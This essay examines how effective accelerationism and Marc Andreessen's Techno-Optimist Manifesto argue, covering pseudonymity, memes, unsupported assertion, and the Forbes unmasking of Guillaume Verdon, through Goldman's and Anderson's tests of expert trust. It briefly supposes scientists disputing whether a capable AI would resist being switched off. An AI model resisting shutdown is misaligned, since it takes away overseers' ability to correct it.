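# The epistemic conduct of effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto, and whether it counts against skeptics of AI risk

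## The two movements and who speaks for them

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement whose supporters want to develop technology, above all artificial intelligence, as fast as possible. A few pseudonymous accounts launched it on Twitter in May 2022. In an October 2023 manifesto, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the name techno-optimism to his belief that growth through technology and free markets solves material problems. Supporters of both think that people who warn of an AI catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparable and lasting loss of human control, caused by AI) hold back progress. The two movements have different founders and texts, though journalists often treat them as one. Anyone judging how the movements argue therefore needs to know who made each argument.

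### From Nick Land to a tweet

The accelerationism in e/acc's name goes back to Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. Land described capitalism and technology as a single runaway process that feeds on its own output, grows more intelligent and escapes the control of the people who think they direct it. He welcomed this process, including its displacement of humans. He later became a leading writer of neoreaction, a right-wing movement that would replace liberal democracy with something closer to monarchy. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, an essay hostile to the whole scene, adds that he has advocated eugenics. Lichtenberg (2023), in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, called Land the likely source of e/acc's ideas, which had since grown into a belief in pushing innovation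 and capitalism to the limit even at the expense of social stability.

The movements acknowledge fairly little influence from Land. The e/acc founders thank him in one footnote for the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him but says the machine works for humans, which is nearly the opposite of Land's view. Neither adopts his racial politics, and Andreessen writes that technology is indifferent to ethnicity and race.

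Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024) describes how e/acc began. Early in the Covid pandemic, a physicist with a machine-learning job at a large technology company began talking with a handful of other Twitter users about the future on Spaces, the platform's live audio rooms. Many of them also worked for big firms and found them timid, and they used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. The physicist called himself Beff Jezos (@BasedBeffJezos), a play on the name of Amazon's founder. In May 2022 he introduced "effective accelerationism" in a tweet and invited people to join. He has since admitted that the announcement was partly a joke. Several users asked what it meant, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who often criticises the industry, called the people behind it "absolutely bonkers".

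The name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), whose members try to use evidence and calculation to do the most good, and many of whom worry about advanced AI. But the founders' first complaint was about morale. Jezos said on a Twitter Space that engineers at big companies had come to hate themselves for building powerful technology, and that he had wanted an ideology in which "the engineers and builders are heroes". This complaint has no bearing on whether AI could kill everyone. Many of the technologists who took to e/acc did not work on AI, as Asparouhova points out in The New Atlantis, so the label's spread is poor evidence of what the people using it thought about extinction.

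In July 2022 the founders published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on Jezos's Substack newsletter, a list of short points that, by their own account, grew out of public and private conversations. It moves from thermodynamics to free markets, arguing that life and civilisation are ways of capturing energy, that markets find and use energy better than planners do, and that people should therefore help the process along. The founders wrote for readers who already knew some of the discussion and would not be put off by a fluctuation-dissipation theorem. Near the end they turn to opponents, whom they call "AGI alarmists" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person at most mental work). They also refer readers to posts by @bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, and to an "original post" by someone called Swarthy, so e/acc had at least three voices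 in its first summer.

### Andreessen's two texts

Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had been writing essays in praise of technology since at least 2011. On 6 June 2023 he published *Why AI Will Save the World* on the firm's site.

Andreessen's essay followed two public warnings about AI. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, had called on AI laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. At the end of May senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed a short statement about the "risk of extinction from AI". Andreessen said on a podcast that he wrote because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*), so his audience was legislators and the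 public that presses them to act. He takes up five fears about AI and rejects four, but grants that AI will help bad people do bad things. He proposes to counter this with existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI. He also urges the United States to push AI into its economy as hard as it can to beat China. He closes by praising AI engineers and saying that his firm is thrilled to back them, which makes his financial interest clear.

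In June Andreessen had been trying to stop a policy, but he wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, for a different reader, one he hoped to recruit. It is much less about AI than about markets, energy, population growth and the virtues of builders. Most of it is a creed, with sentence after sentence beginning "We believe". Andreessen lists the movement's enemies, and near the end he invites everyone to join, including people who hold the ideas he has just attacked.

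The best-known link between Andreessen and e/acc is the list of "patron saints" at the end of the manifesto, which he gives in place of notes and citations. He promises that anyone who reads them will become a techno-optimist. @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first because the list is alphabetical and the "@" sign puts them at the top. Its 56 entries also include Land, Adam Smith, Andy Warhol, Bertrand Russell and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel. Nobody could agree with all of them, so the listing shows little more than that Andreessen read the two accounts and recommended them.

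Other evidence ties Andreessen more closely to e/acc. The body of the manifesto does not contain the word "e/acc", but he does profess "accelerationism" there. He had already added "e/acc" to his profile by early September, as had Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, according to the Irish Times' *Tech titans push for their utopia but at what cost* (2023). In November, the day after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive Sam Altman, Andreessen posted "E/acc!", which Lichtenberg took as a sign that he saw the affair as accelerationists against "doomers". The Forbes article *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023), which identified Jezos as the engineer Guillaume Verdon, reported that by December several dozen prominent people in Silicon Valley had begun to align themselves with the label.

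By then some of the press had the order of events backwards. Smith (2023), in *Can Marc Andreessen’s e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, described e/acc as a subculture that Andreessen had inspired, but Jezos's tweet is seventeen months older than the manifesto. Andreessen lent an existing movement his fame and perhaps some respectability. It is fair to connect him with what he endorsed, but unfair to hold him responsible for every account that carries the tag, or to hold those accounts responsible for his manifesto.

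### A movement without members

E/acc has no membership list and no officers, so nobody can expel anyone from it. Its adherents call it leaderless, as Studio Dirt observed, even though everyone knows which account made it famous. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) reports that Verdon, in his first video after Forbes named him, called e/acc a framework that others can fork, meaning copy and develop in their own direction. The founders had already acknowledged differences within e/acc in 2022. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, they wrote that only "parts of e/acc", including Beff, consider themselves post-humanists, people who expect intelligence to move on to non-biological bodies.

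So "e/acc says" can only mean that a particular person said it. Verdon is not committed to a stranger's cruel meme, and Garry Tan need not share Verdon's views on the post-human future. The movement's loose structure also means that its founders can blame a remark that turns out badly on someone else's version of e/acc. The reasonable course is to hold people to what they wrote or repeated themselves, and to treat the rest as weaker evidence about the culture around them. Andreessen's case is simpler because he signed and dated what he wrote, though he writes as "we" on behalf of followers who did not sign it.

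### Speed, danger and regulation

People on both sides tend to describe accelerationist views as a single package. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* writes that e/acc people dismiss extinction risk, want AGI at maximum speed and reject any regulation of the industry. The notes to a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a podcast episode about the June essay, cover AI's promise, the case for open markets over regulation and the misplaced fear of catastrophe in one sentence. But wanting AI sooner, thinking catastrophe unlikely and opposing regulation are separate positions, and none entails either of the others. The first is a preference about pace, the second is a forecast, and the third is a view about what governments do well.

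In 2023, Altman wanted to build AI quickly and was doing so. He also signed the extinction statement and told the Senate that OpenAI wanted to work with government to prevent harm. Asparouhova reports in The New Atlantis that some onlookers suspected the large laboratories of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that favor the firms already in front. They may have been right about his motives, but these positions are consistent, and someone else could hold them all sincerely.

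In Citation Needed, White objects that effective altruists and effective accelerationists both assume super-powerful AI is coming soon. She thinks talk of AI turning everyone into paperclips draws attention away from algorithmic bias and badly paid hidden labour. She doesn't estimate the risk of extinction, but it is plainly not what worries her. She still wants guardrails, and she scorns people who would develop AI as fast as possible.

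Opposition to regulation is harder to find on its own. No prominent figure in the disputes of 2023 seems to have opposed regulation while also fearing catastrophe and wanting AI to come more slowly. But Andreessen supplies an argument for that position. In his a16z essay he borrows an economists' story about Prohibition, in which sincere reformers (the "Baptists") gave cover to people who profited from the ban (the "Bootleggers"). He says the bootleggers get what they want even when the Baptists are right. Someone terrified of AI could accept all of this and conclude that a licensing law would hand the technology to a few large firms without making it any safer.

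The founders of e/acc mostly do hold the package, with one qualification. The @bayeslord account complained about tweets claiming that e/acc opposes work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, and called such work valuable "reliability engineering". Asparouhova in The New Atlantis takes this as a sign that the founders do not preach wilful ignorance of risk. That seems right, but engineers also do reliability work on technologies they don't expect to cause human extinction. The tweet is therefore consistent with the description in Truthdig's critical essay *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that accelerationists rate the existential risk as very low or nonexistent. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), which introduces an interview with him, gives his aim as AGI that arrives quickly and stays beyond the control of any single corporation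 or government.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in November 2023, six weeks after the manifesto. Turing Church calls it a fork of e/acc. Buterin agreed with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it usually leads to more deaths. But he thought AI deserved special caution because it could leave humans no longer in charge, or no longer alive. He proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines and secure software, rather than accelerating everything at once. His example shows that an accelerationist can take catastrophe seriously, so a person's forecast can't be inferred from the label alone.

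### Judging a claim and judging its defence

Technical skeptics are people with relevant expertise who give reasons for thinking an AI catastrophe unlikely, or the usual arguments for it weak. Many of them have never called themselves e/acc, and some would object to the label. They share with Verdon and Andreessen the forecast that a catastrophe is unlikely. A reader who has seen the movements argue through pseudonymous accounts, memes and unsupported assertions may trust these skeptics less as a result. Is that inference sound, or should the reader judge the skeptics on their own record?

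Answering this question requires judging a claim separately from the epistemic conduct of the person making it. In June 2023 Andreessen wrote that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Whether that claim is right depends on what AI systems are and do, not on his tone. His epistemic conduct is how he formed, supported, stated and revised the claim, including whether he gave reasons, answered the best objection, and corrected himself when facts went against him. Andreessen held others to this kind of standard when he asked the "doomers" for a testable hypothesis, and readers may ask the same of him.

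Knowing whether a writer is scrupulous does not settle whether the writer's claim is true, or vice versa. But most people cannot check a claim about AI by inspecting a system, so they rely on the writer's conduct instead. It is not obvious how much they should rely on it.

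## What a person's conduct in argument tells a non-expert

Suppose two computer scientists disagree about whether a very capable AI system would resist being switched off. One has published a proof, and the other replies that it relies on an assumption that no real system satisfies. Most readers could not settle the matter by reading both papers, because they would also need to know which assumptions are reasonable. But they can check whether each scientist answered the other, who pays each of them, and how their earlier predictions turned out.

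Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, observes that laypeople mostly decide what to believe about science by deciding whom to believe. This can be rational. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a driver in a parked car with his eyes closed while somebody nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe what he hears, but he loses it when he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

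### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two apparent experts who contradict each other, when the novice has no opinion in the field worth relying on. He lists five kinds of evidence:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials;
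4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' past track records.

Novices have trouble using experts' arguments because the arguments rely on statements that only specialists can check, but they can watch how the experts answer each other. If one expert rebuts every piece of evidence her rival offers, and he never rebuts hers, she probably knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether any single rebuttal is correct. The novice infers her expertise from her performance, then infers from her expertise that her conclusion is more likely to be right, and either inference can fail. Goldman puts much less weight on quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too.

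Agreement from other experts adds weight to a claim only if they would have been less likely to agree had it been false. A guru's disciples, who believe whatever he believes, add no weight to his claims, however many there are. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that going by the number of experts on each side is often a bad idea, but disputes the general principle behind this argument and says that its formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption.

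Novices can often find out what interests an expert has. Goldman cites Mark Friedberg and colleagues, who in 1999 compared published reports on new cancer drugs. Reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. But Goldman adds that both sides in a dispute often have interests that compromise them.

He thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people today can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have knowledge that other people lack. With AI catastrophe, nobody can wait for the outcome and then score the forecasters. Readers can score smaller forecasts, such as what AI systems will be able to do next year, but being right about those is only partial evidence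 of being right about extinction.

### Anderson's tests of honesty and responsibility

Anderson wanted tests that anyone with a high-school education and web access could apply, and she tried them out on the American dispute over climate change. The reader makes three judgments about a speaker, one of which is about expertise. Anderson ranks expertise from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to leaders of the field in question. The weight a speaker deserves rises most steeply once the speaker does active research in that field.

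A non-expert can also judge whether a speaker is honest. Reasons for doubt include funding from people with a stake in the claim, past plagiarism or faked data, cherry-picked evidence, quotations taken out of context, persistent misrepresentation of opponents, and false accusations that opponents are dishonest.

The remaining judgment is about epistemic responsibility, by which Anderson means answering to other inquirers for what one claims. Someone who keeps making a claim while ignoring counterarguments from people with relevant expertise is dogmatic. Someone who expects others to believe it on his say-so, and refuses to answer for it, is arrogant. She lists four signs of irresponsibility:

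- evading peer review, for instance by withholding data or methods, or by taking ideas to the press or to politicians before making the case to experts;
- "dialogic irrationality", which means repeating a claim after others have publicly refuted it, without responding to the refutation;
- advancing crackpot theories in other fields, such as the theory that HIV does not cause AIDS;
- choosing to associate with crackpots, for instance by publishing their work.

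Dialogic irrationality is the most useful of these for judging how someone argues. In Anderson's example, a man who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist answers with a line of whale fossils that begins with a four-legged land animal and shows gradual changes in limbs, nostrils and teeth. The man repeats his claim. A listener who knows nothing about fossils can tell that he has not addressed the evidence. If he had said that two of the fossils were reptiles, he would have been wrong, but he would have addressed it, and the listener could not have faulted him on this test.

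The test therefore identifies people who ignore objections but not people who answer them badly. It also applies only to real exchanges, because a writer who hasn't addressed an objection that nobody put to him hasn't evaded it.

A paper from the Reuters Institute (2026) includes Anderson's criteria in a chapter for journalists on when to trust others, but the criteria apply imperfectly to AI. Climate experts argued in peer-reviewed journals, so avoiding those journals was a reason for distrust. People on every side of the dispute about AI catastrophe make their case in blog posts, podcasts and company announcements, so a test that penalises this would count against nearly everyone. Laypeople could also rely on a consensus in climate science, where 97% of the most expert group in one survey agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. AI researchers have no such agreement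 about catastrophe, and Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until a consensus forms. Her criteria can therefore give a reader reason to trust one speaker less and still leave them with nobody to trust instead.

### How much a sign is worth

Bad conduct in argument might be evidence about the speaker's reliability, the truth of the claim, or the reliability of other people who make the same claim. The speaker's reliability is the easiest to reason about, because it consists partly of how they conduct themselves. Conclusions about other people require facts about how they arrived at the claim, which one speaker's behaviour does not show.

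How far a piece of conduct should move a reader depends on how often careless and careful people behave that way. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't change the probability of the hypothesis.

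A reader might start at even odds, 1 to 1, that an author is careless, then find that the author's text makes large claims and supports none of them. If careless authors write such a text 80% of the time and careful authors 20%, the likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. The odds that the author is careless become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

Now suppose the text is a manifesto. People write manifestos to rally readers, and even scrupulous authors often leave out the evidence. If careless authors leave a manifesto unsupported 90% of the time and careful authors 60%, the likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5. Even odds that the author is careless become 3 to 2, a probability of only 60%. The reader therefore learns much less about the author from the same unsupported assertions.

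Nobody has measured these percentages. They are invented numbers whose only purpose is to show why genre matters.

If careful authors support their manifestos with evidence 40% of the time and careless authors 10%, then finding evidence in a manifesto multiplies the odds that its author is careful by four. Supporting claims in a genre where readers don't expect it is therefore good evidence of care, even though leaving the support out is only weak evidence of carelessness.

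Writing a manifesto only partly excuses the lack of evidence, though, because the author chose the genre. If careless people are drawn to forms of writing that require no evidence, then choosing such a form is itself some evidence of carelessness. A reader can check what else the author has written. Goldman points out that an expert may state a view without support in one place and defend it in detail in a journal or at a conference that the novice never hears about. The bare statement hardly counts against its author if such a defence exists, but genre no longer explains the missing evidence if critics have asked for a defence for years and none has appeared anywhere.

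Readers can also go wrong by treating related habits as separate evidence. Suppose an author writes under a pseudonym, jokes and gives no sources, and each habit has a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 3.4, which would make carelessness 77% likely. But multiplying is valid only if, among careful authors and among careless ones, having one habit doesn't make the others more likely. On Twitter the three tend to occur together because the platform encourages all of them, so the second and third add little evidence, and the figure should stay much nearer the 60% that one habit alone would give.

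### From the speaker to the claim

Learning that a specialist is careless can remove a reason to believe their claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Suppose a careful specialist would call an AI catastrophe unlikely 90% of the time if it is unlikely, and 30% of the time if it isn't. A reader who starts at even odds and hears the specialist call it unlikely moves to 3 to 1, or 75%, that it is. If the reader then learns that this specialist is careless and would have said the same thing 60% of the time in either case, the statement is no longer evidence and the reader goes back to 50%.

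The reader's confidence in the claim does not fall below 50% because, like the driver who sees the blindfold, the reader has lost a reason to believe without gaining a reason to disbelieve. A speaker's word counts against a claim only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false. That might be true of a hired spokesman whose firm pays for denials mainly when the accusations are true, but it isn't true of people who are merely sloppy.

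Bad arguments can also count against a claim when its ablest defenders, with plenty of time and motive, all produce only slogans. If the claim were true and easy to defend, they would presumably have found a good argument, so their failure is modest evidence that none exists. One author's failure is very little evidence of this, since someone else's paper may contain the argument.

This distinction also clarifies when arguing ad hominem, or against the person, is a fallacy. Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* defines the fallacy as attacking the character or circumstances of someone who advances a statement or argument, instead of trying to disprove it. A personal attack on its own is a claim about the person, and it may be true. A critic can fairly say that Andreessen's firm makes money from AI companies, but commits the fallacy by concluding from this that AI is dangerous.

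Battaly's *Attacking Character* (2010) argues that if a doctor was dogmatic in diagnosing a patient, a listener should not accept the diagnosis solely on her say-so. The listener should still judge any argument she gives on its merits, and may learn from it, because people with bad intellectual habits sometimes produce sound arguments. Battaly also separates intellectual faults from moral ones. A doctor's cruelty is usually less relevant to her diagnosis than her ignoring the alternatives, so an argument that starts from her cruelty needs more support. By the same reasoning, a writer's rudeness matters less than a refusal to consider that he might be wrong.

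Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, denies that personal attacks are a type of fallacy. He defines a fallacy as a mistake in reasoning that people commonly make and that deceives others, and he finds that real personal attacks seldom fit. In one of his examples, a 2006 letter to a Canadian newspaper, a fur-industry executive listed Brigitte Bardot's convictions for inciting hatred after she campaigned against the seal hunt. The press had reported an appeal from her but no arguments, and the appeal got attention because she was famous, so Hitchcock thinks it was relevant to question her standing. He is more critical of a reviewer who dismissed a philosopher's serious argument as "inane", which he calls an inadequate response but not a fallacy.

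*Does Virtue Epistemology Provide a Better Account of the Ad Hominem Argument?* defends the stricter textbook view in a 2010 reply to Christopher Johnson, who had argued that reasoning about the speaker is reasonable more often than the textbooks allow. It argues that his approach is vague and gives self-defeating advice. Readers of the movements' texts don't need to settle what counts as an ad hominem. They can fairly ask how trustworthy an author is when he offers only his word, but someone still has to answer any argument he gives. Andreessen's argument that licensing laws end up serving the firms they license, for example, depends on how such laws have worked, which readers can look into without trusting him.

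### Conduct that people can fake

The main objection to relying on conduct is that good conduct is easy to fake. A lobbyist can be patient, courteous and well informed. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outperform experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. He finds similar problems with the other criteria for identifying experts. Climate contrarians found allies with excellent credentials, including a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They dismiss the consensus as groupthink and answer questions about their funding by pointing out that scientists need grants. Levy argues that a novice would need expertise to settle any of these points, and that people mostly use the criteria to extend their existing trust to new speakers.

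Anderson reports an experiment that fits this worry, in which people were more likely to trust an expert who agreed with them. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed participants photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89% of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted him as a trustworthy expert, against 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When an author with the same credentials called it a low risk, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second accepted him.

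There is a good reply for bad conduct, though not for good conduct. Suppose that 95% of honest experts and 90% of hired ones answer objections smoothly. A smooth answer then has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and shows almost nothing. Failing to answer is twice as common among the hired ones, at 10% against 5%, so it still means something. Mimics make good manners worthless as evidence, but they have every reason to avoid the faults on Anderson's list, so someone who commits those faults anyway has revealed something. (These numbers are invented too.)

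Politeness is the wrong thing to look at. The man who denied the whale fossils would still have failed the test if he had been courteous, and a rude opponent who dealt with each fossil would have passed. The list also doesn't work well for people who make no effort to look scholarly. A physicist who jokes online may be careful in his published papers, so the reader has to compare him with other people joking online.

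Levy concedes that the criteria are appropriate and filter out some unreliable testimony. He thinks they fail in disputes that persist, because the disputes they can settle have usually ended already. That seems right when well-prepared specialists answer each other in detail. A reader who cannot follow such an argument learns little from watching it, and does best to hold a moderate opinion tentatively. But a reader can decide how far to rely on one text without settling the whole dispute. Kahan's result is a reason to ask first whether the same behaviour would seem as damning in someone on one's own side.

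### Four habits to examine

Four habits of e/acc and of Andreessen's manifesto call for this kind of weighing: pseudonymity, memes, naming enemies and unsupported assertion. Readers who don't know who a writer is can't look up the writer's credentials, employer or past predictions. Memes seldom take the form of a reply, so it is hard to tell whether the person posting one has taken in an objection. People who name their opponents as enemies may go on to misrepresent them or falsely accuse them of dishonesty, both of which Anderson counts against a speaker's honesty. Unsupported assertion gives readers no argument to examine. How much each habit counts against a person depends on how often careful people do the same when writing in the same place for the same readers.

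## Arguing under a pseudonym

A pseudonymous writer, unlike an anonymous one, keeps using an invented name, so readers can connect the writer's statements with each other but not with a person. Paterson (2020), in *Sincerely, Anonymous*, gives the example of Lois Lane, who recognises Superman in costume but doesn't know that he is her colleague Clark Kent. Readers can therefore judge a pseudonymous account by how its predictions turned out and whether its owner admits mistakes, but not by the owner's credentials or investments.

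Some writers want readers to take an invented name for a real one, as Mary Ann Evans did when she signed her novels "George Eliot". Others use an obviously invented name, such as Edward Gorey's playful anagram "Ogdred Weary". "Beff Jezos" is plainly a joke name, so readers knew the writer was withholding something and could be more sceptical if they chose. Paterson still holds people who hide their identities responsible for making their credentials harder to check. How far that counts against them depends on their reasons, and she thinks a whistleblower who fears retaliation has a good one.

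Goldberg (2013), in *Anonymous Assertions*, argues that audiences have "generic grounds for skepticism" about anonymous assertions, including those made under an untraceable pseudonym. His reason is that people who assert something imply that they are in a position to know it, and if they turn out to have spoken carelessly they can lose trust, friends or a job. An untraceable speaker escapes these penalties, and both speaker and audience know it. But a reader who knows the subject, and can see that nobody would have arrived at such a claim by luck, may reasonably accept it from an unknown writer.

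His argument fits a single unsigned message better than a name someone has used for years, because the owner of an established account has followers to lose. Frost-Arnold's *Trustworthiness and Truth* cites figures suggesting that a lasting name matters. In one study of Wikipedia, 4% of edits were vandalism, and anonymous users made 97% of those. In another, unregistered users had contributed about 31% of the page versions. On the rough assumption that both figures hold for the same edits, vandalism was more than three times as likely as other editing to come from someone unregistered, though about seven in eight unregistered edits were still harmless. Registered users can choose any name, so this comparison is largely between people with no lasting name and people with a lasting, often invented one.

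Followers may not punish inaccuracy, however. Studio Dirt reports that Verdon told Forbes the intensity of his online persona was "what gets algorithmically amplified". An account that grows through intensity has a reputation to protect, but it isn't necessarily a reputation for accuracy.

### Work that readers could check without its author

In 1908 William Gosset, a chemist at the Guinness brewery in Dublin, published the result behind the t-test, which statisticians use to judge how far they can trust the average of a small sample. He signed the article "Student" because Guinness did not want its staff to publish under their own names. He set out his assumptions and his mathematics, and he tested the result by drawing 750 samples of four from the measurements of 3,000 criminals. He had guessed part of the mathematics correctly, and Ronald Fisher published a full proof in 1915. Anyone who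 can follow Fisher's proof can judge the result without knowing who Student was.

Nicolas Bourbaki is the name under which a group of mainly French mathematicians has published textbooks since the 1930s. The name conceals who wrote which chapter, but a trained reader can check the proofs line by line.

The Federalist Papers are a harder case, and a closer one to e/acc because they were campaign essays. In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote 85 essays, signed "Publius", to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the proposed United States Constitution. Readers could check what Publius said about its clauses against the text. Opponents writing as "Brutus" and "Cato" published objections, so readers could also see which ones he answered. But nobody could yet check his predictions about how the new government would behave. In judging those, it would have helped readers to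 know that Hamilton and Madison had been members of the convention that wrote the Constitution.

*A Gay Girl in Damascus*, a blog that Frost-Arnold discusses at length, is at the other extreme. For four months in 2011, Tom MacMaster, an American in Edinburgh, wrote it as Amina Arraf, an invented lesbian Syrian-American living through the uprising in Syria. Readers believed the blog's account of her life because they thought she was there, so they had no reason left to believe any of it once bloggers and journalists exposed him.

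Tom MacMaster's blog posts as Amina were credible only if Amina existed, but readers could check the statistics William Gosset published as "Student" without knowing who he was. Most people who argue under a pseudonym make some claims of each kind, so readers have to judge each claim separately.

### Forbes names Beff Jezos

On 1 December 2023, Emily Baker-White identified @BasedBeffJezos in Forbes as Guillaume Verdon. Forbes had matched details Jezos gave about himself with public facts about Verdon. Catalin Grigoras, who directs the National Center for Media Forensics at the University of Colorado Denver, then compared recordings of Jezos with talks Verdon had given under his own name. According to Forbes, the comparison favoured Verdon over any other speaker by almost three million to one.

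If that figure is a likelihood ratio, as is usual in forensic voice comparison, it is less conclusive than it sounds. Had Verdon been one of a million equally likely speakers, a ratio of three million to one would still leave about a one-in-four chance that the voice was someone else's. But the biographical details had already narrowed the field to very few people, so the chance of a mistake is negligible. Verdon also confirmed that he ran the account.

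Forbes said that naming Verdon was in the public interest because Jezos's influence was growing. Mike Solana answered the next day in Pirate Wires (2023), the technology publication he edits. He argued that an early-stage founder with 50,000 followers had too little power to be worth unmasking, and that Verdon had given Forbes an interview under "extreme emotional duress". He thought Forbes's real targets were Andreessen and Garry Tan. Studio Dirt soon afterwards reported 67,100 followers for Jezos, so the publicity may have increased the number. Some people who feared that Verdon's programme could kill everyone also condemned Forbes.

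Many of the objectors called the article doxing. Birdwatch Archive (2023) preserves a note that a user of X wrote that weekend for the site's crowd-sourced fact-checking program. The user accused Forbes of doxing, defined in the note as publishing information that identifies someone without their consent. Forbes did that, but a reporter who reveals who owns a shell company does too, so the word doesn't settle whether Forbes was right. The user marked the post as misleading but didn't dispute any fact in the article.

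Solana's point about power is weak, because a follower count is a poor measure of influence for an account that Andreessen had publicly recommended. A better objection to the unmasking is that it could harm other people. Frost-Arnold calls the unmasking of suspicious accounts "investigative accountability" and warns that it can frighten people who have far more to lose than the person exposed. A gay Syrian blogger writing as Daniel Nassar, who had raised doubts about Amina, went "back to the closet" on social media after her story brought attention to bloggers like him. Verdon was in no such danger. He and his friends had first hidden their names to avoid trouble at work, and he had been running his own company since 2022. But an engineer with a pseudonymous account and a nervous employer could reasonably have taken the article as a warning.

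Forbes could have withheld the name of the account's owner and reported only that he ran an AI company. Goldberg describes a similar arrangement, a "security wall", in which a trusted body knows who the speaker is and vouches for them. Forbes's readers would have learned about the owner's financial stake, but they could not have compared what he said under his two names, and others might soon have identified him. Forbes had a strong reason to report the stake and a weaker one to print the name.

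### What readers learned

Verdon turned out to have relevant expertise. He had led a quantum computing team at X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, according to SiliconANGLE's *Extropic raises $14.1M to build ‘physics-based computing’ hardware for generative AI* (2023). So when he wrote as Jezos about thermodynamics or machine learning, he knew the subject professionally. His expertise deserves some weight on how AI systems work, but much less on whether they could end in catastrophe, which is not a question about physics. On that question, he ranks above laypeople and below those who research it in Anderson's ranking of expertise.

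Verdon also had a commercial interest as chief executive of Extropic, a start-up designing a new kind of computer hardware for AI. Three days after the Forbes article, Extropic announced $14.1 million in seed funding. FinSMEs (2023) lists Garry Tan and Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, among the backers. The New Atlantis includes both among the technology figures whose attention e/acc had caught. If Tan had already invested by that autumn, people who saw the e/acc label in his profile could not have known that he was also backing the company of e/acc's founder.

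A company like Extropic does better if its customers build AI quickly than if governments make them pause. Verdon's stake in the company is only weak evidence that he is insincere, because someone who truly thinks AI should come as fast as possible might well start a company to speed it up. The stake is a better reason to seek a second opinion from someone with nothing to gain.

Readers could have guessed at his background before Forbes named him. The founders' notes of 2022 are full of physics, and Jezos had revealed enough about his life for reporters to match it with Verdon's. His company was harder to guess. Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, reports that few people had known that the founder of Extropic was behind the account, and Extropic was in stealth, keeping its work out of public view. Andreessen's June essay, by contrast, had made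 his stake plain.

### The persona after the unmasking

The day after the article appeared, Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his real name, and he was soon giving interviews. In a December conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he explained that he had wanted people to judge his ideas apart from his status. This is a good reason for a former Google physicist to hide his credentials, which might have won him more deference than his arguments deserved, but it doesn't justify hiding his company.

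Verdon defended billionaires on the same programme, calling their power "kind of proof-of-stake voting", a reference to cryptocurrency networks that give more say to people who have put up more money. He argued that Musk and Bezos can plan over decades or centuries, whereas politicians win elections by speaking well on television. Listeners can dispute that argument without knowing anything about him. But he had also given reasons as Jezos, so giving them under his own name doesn't show that being named changed how he argued.

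His treatment of critics didn't clearly change after he was named, either. As Jezos he had backed out of a debate with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Days after Forbes named him, he insultingly turned down another with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Early in 2024 he did debate Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety company Conjecture and thought Verdon's programme disastrous. One long debate is an improvement, but his new fame could explain it as easily as his new accountability.

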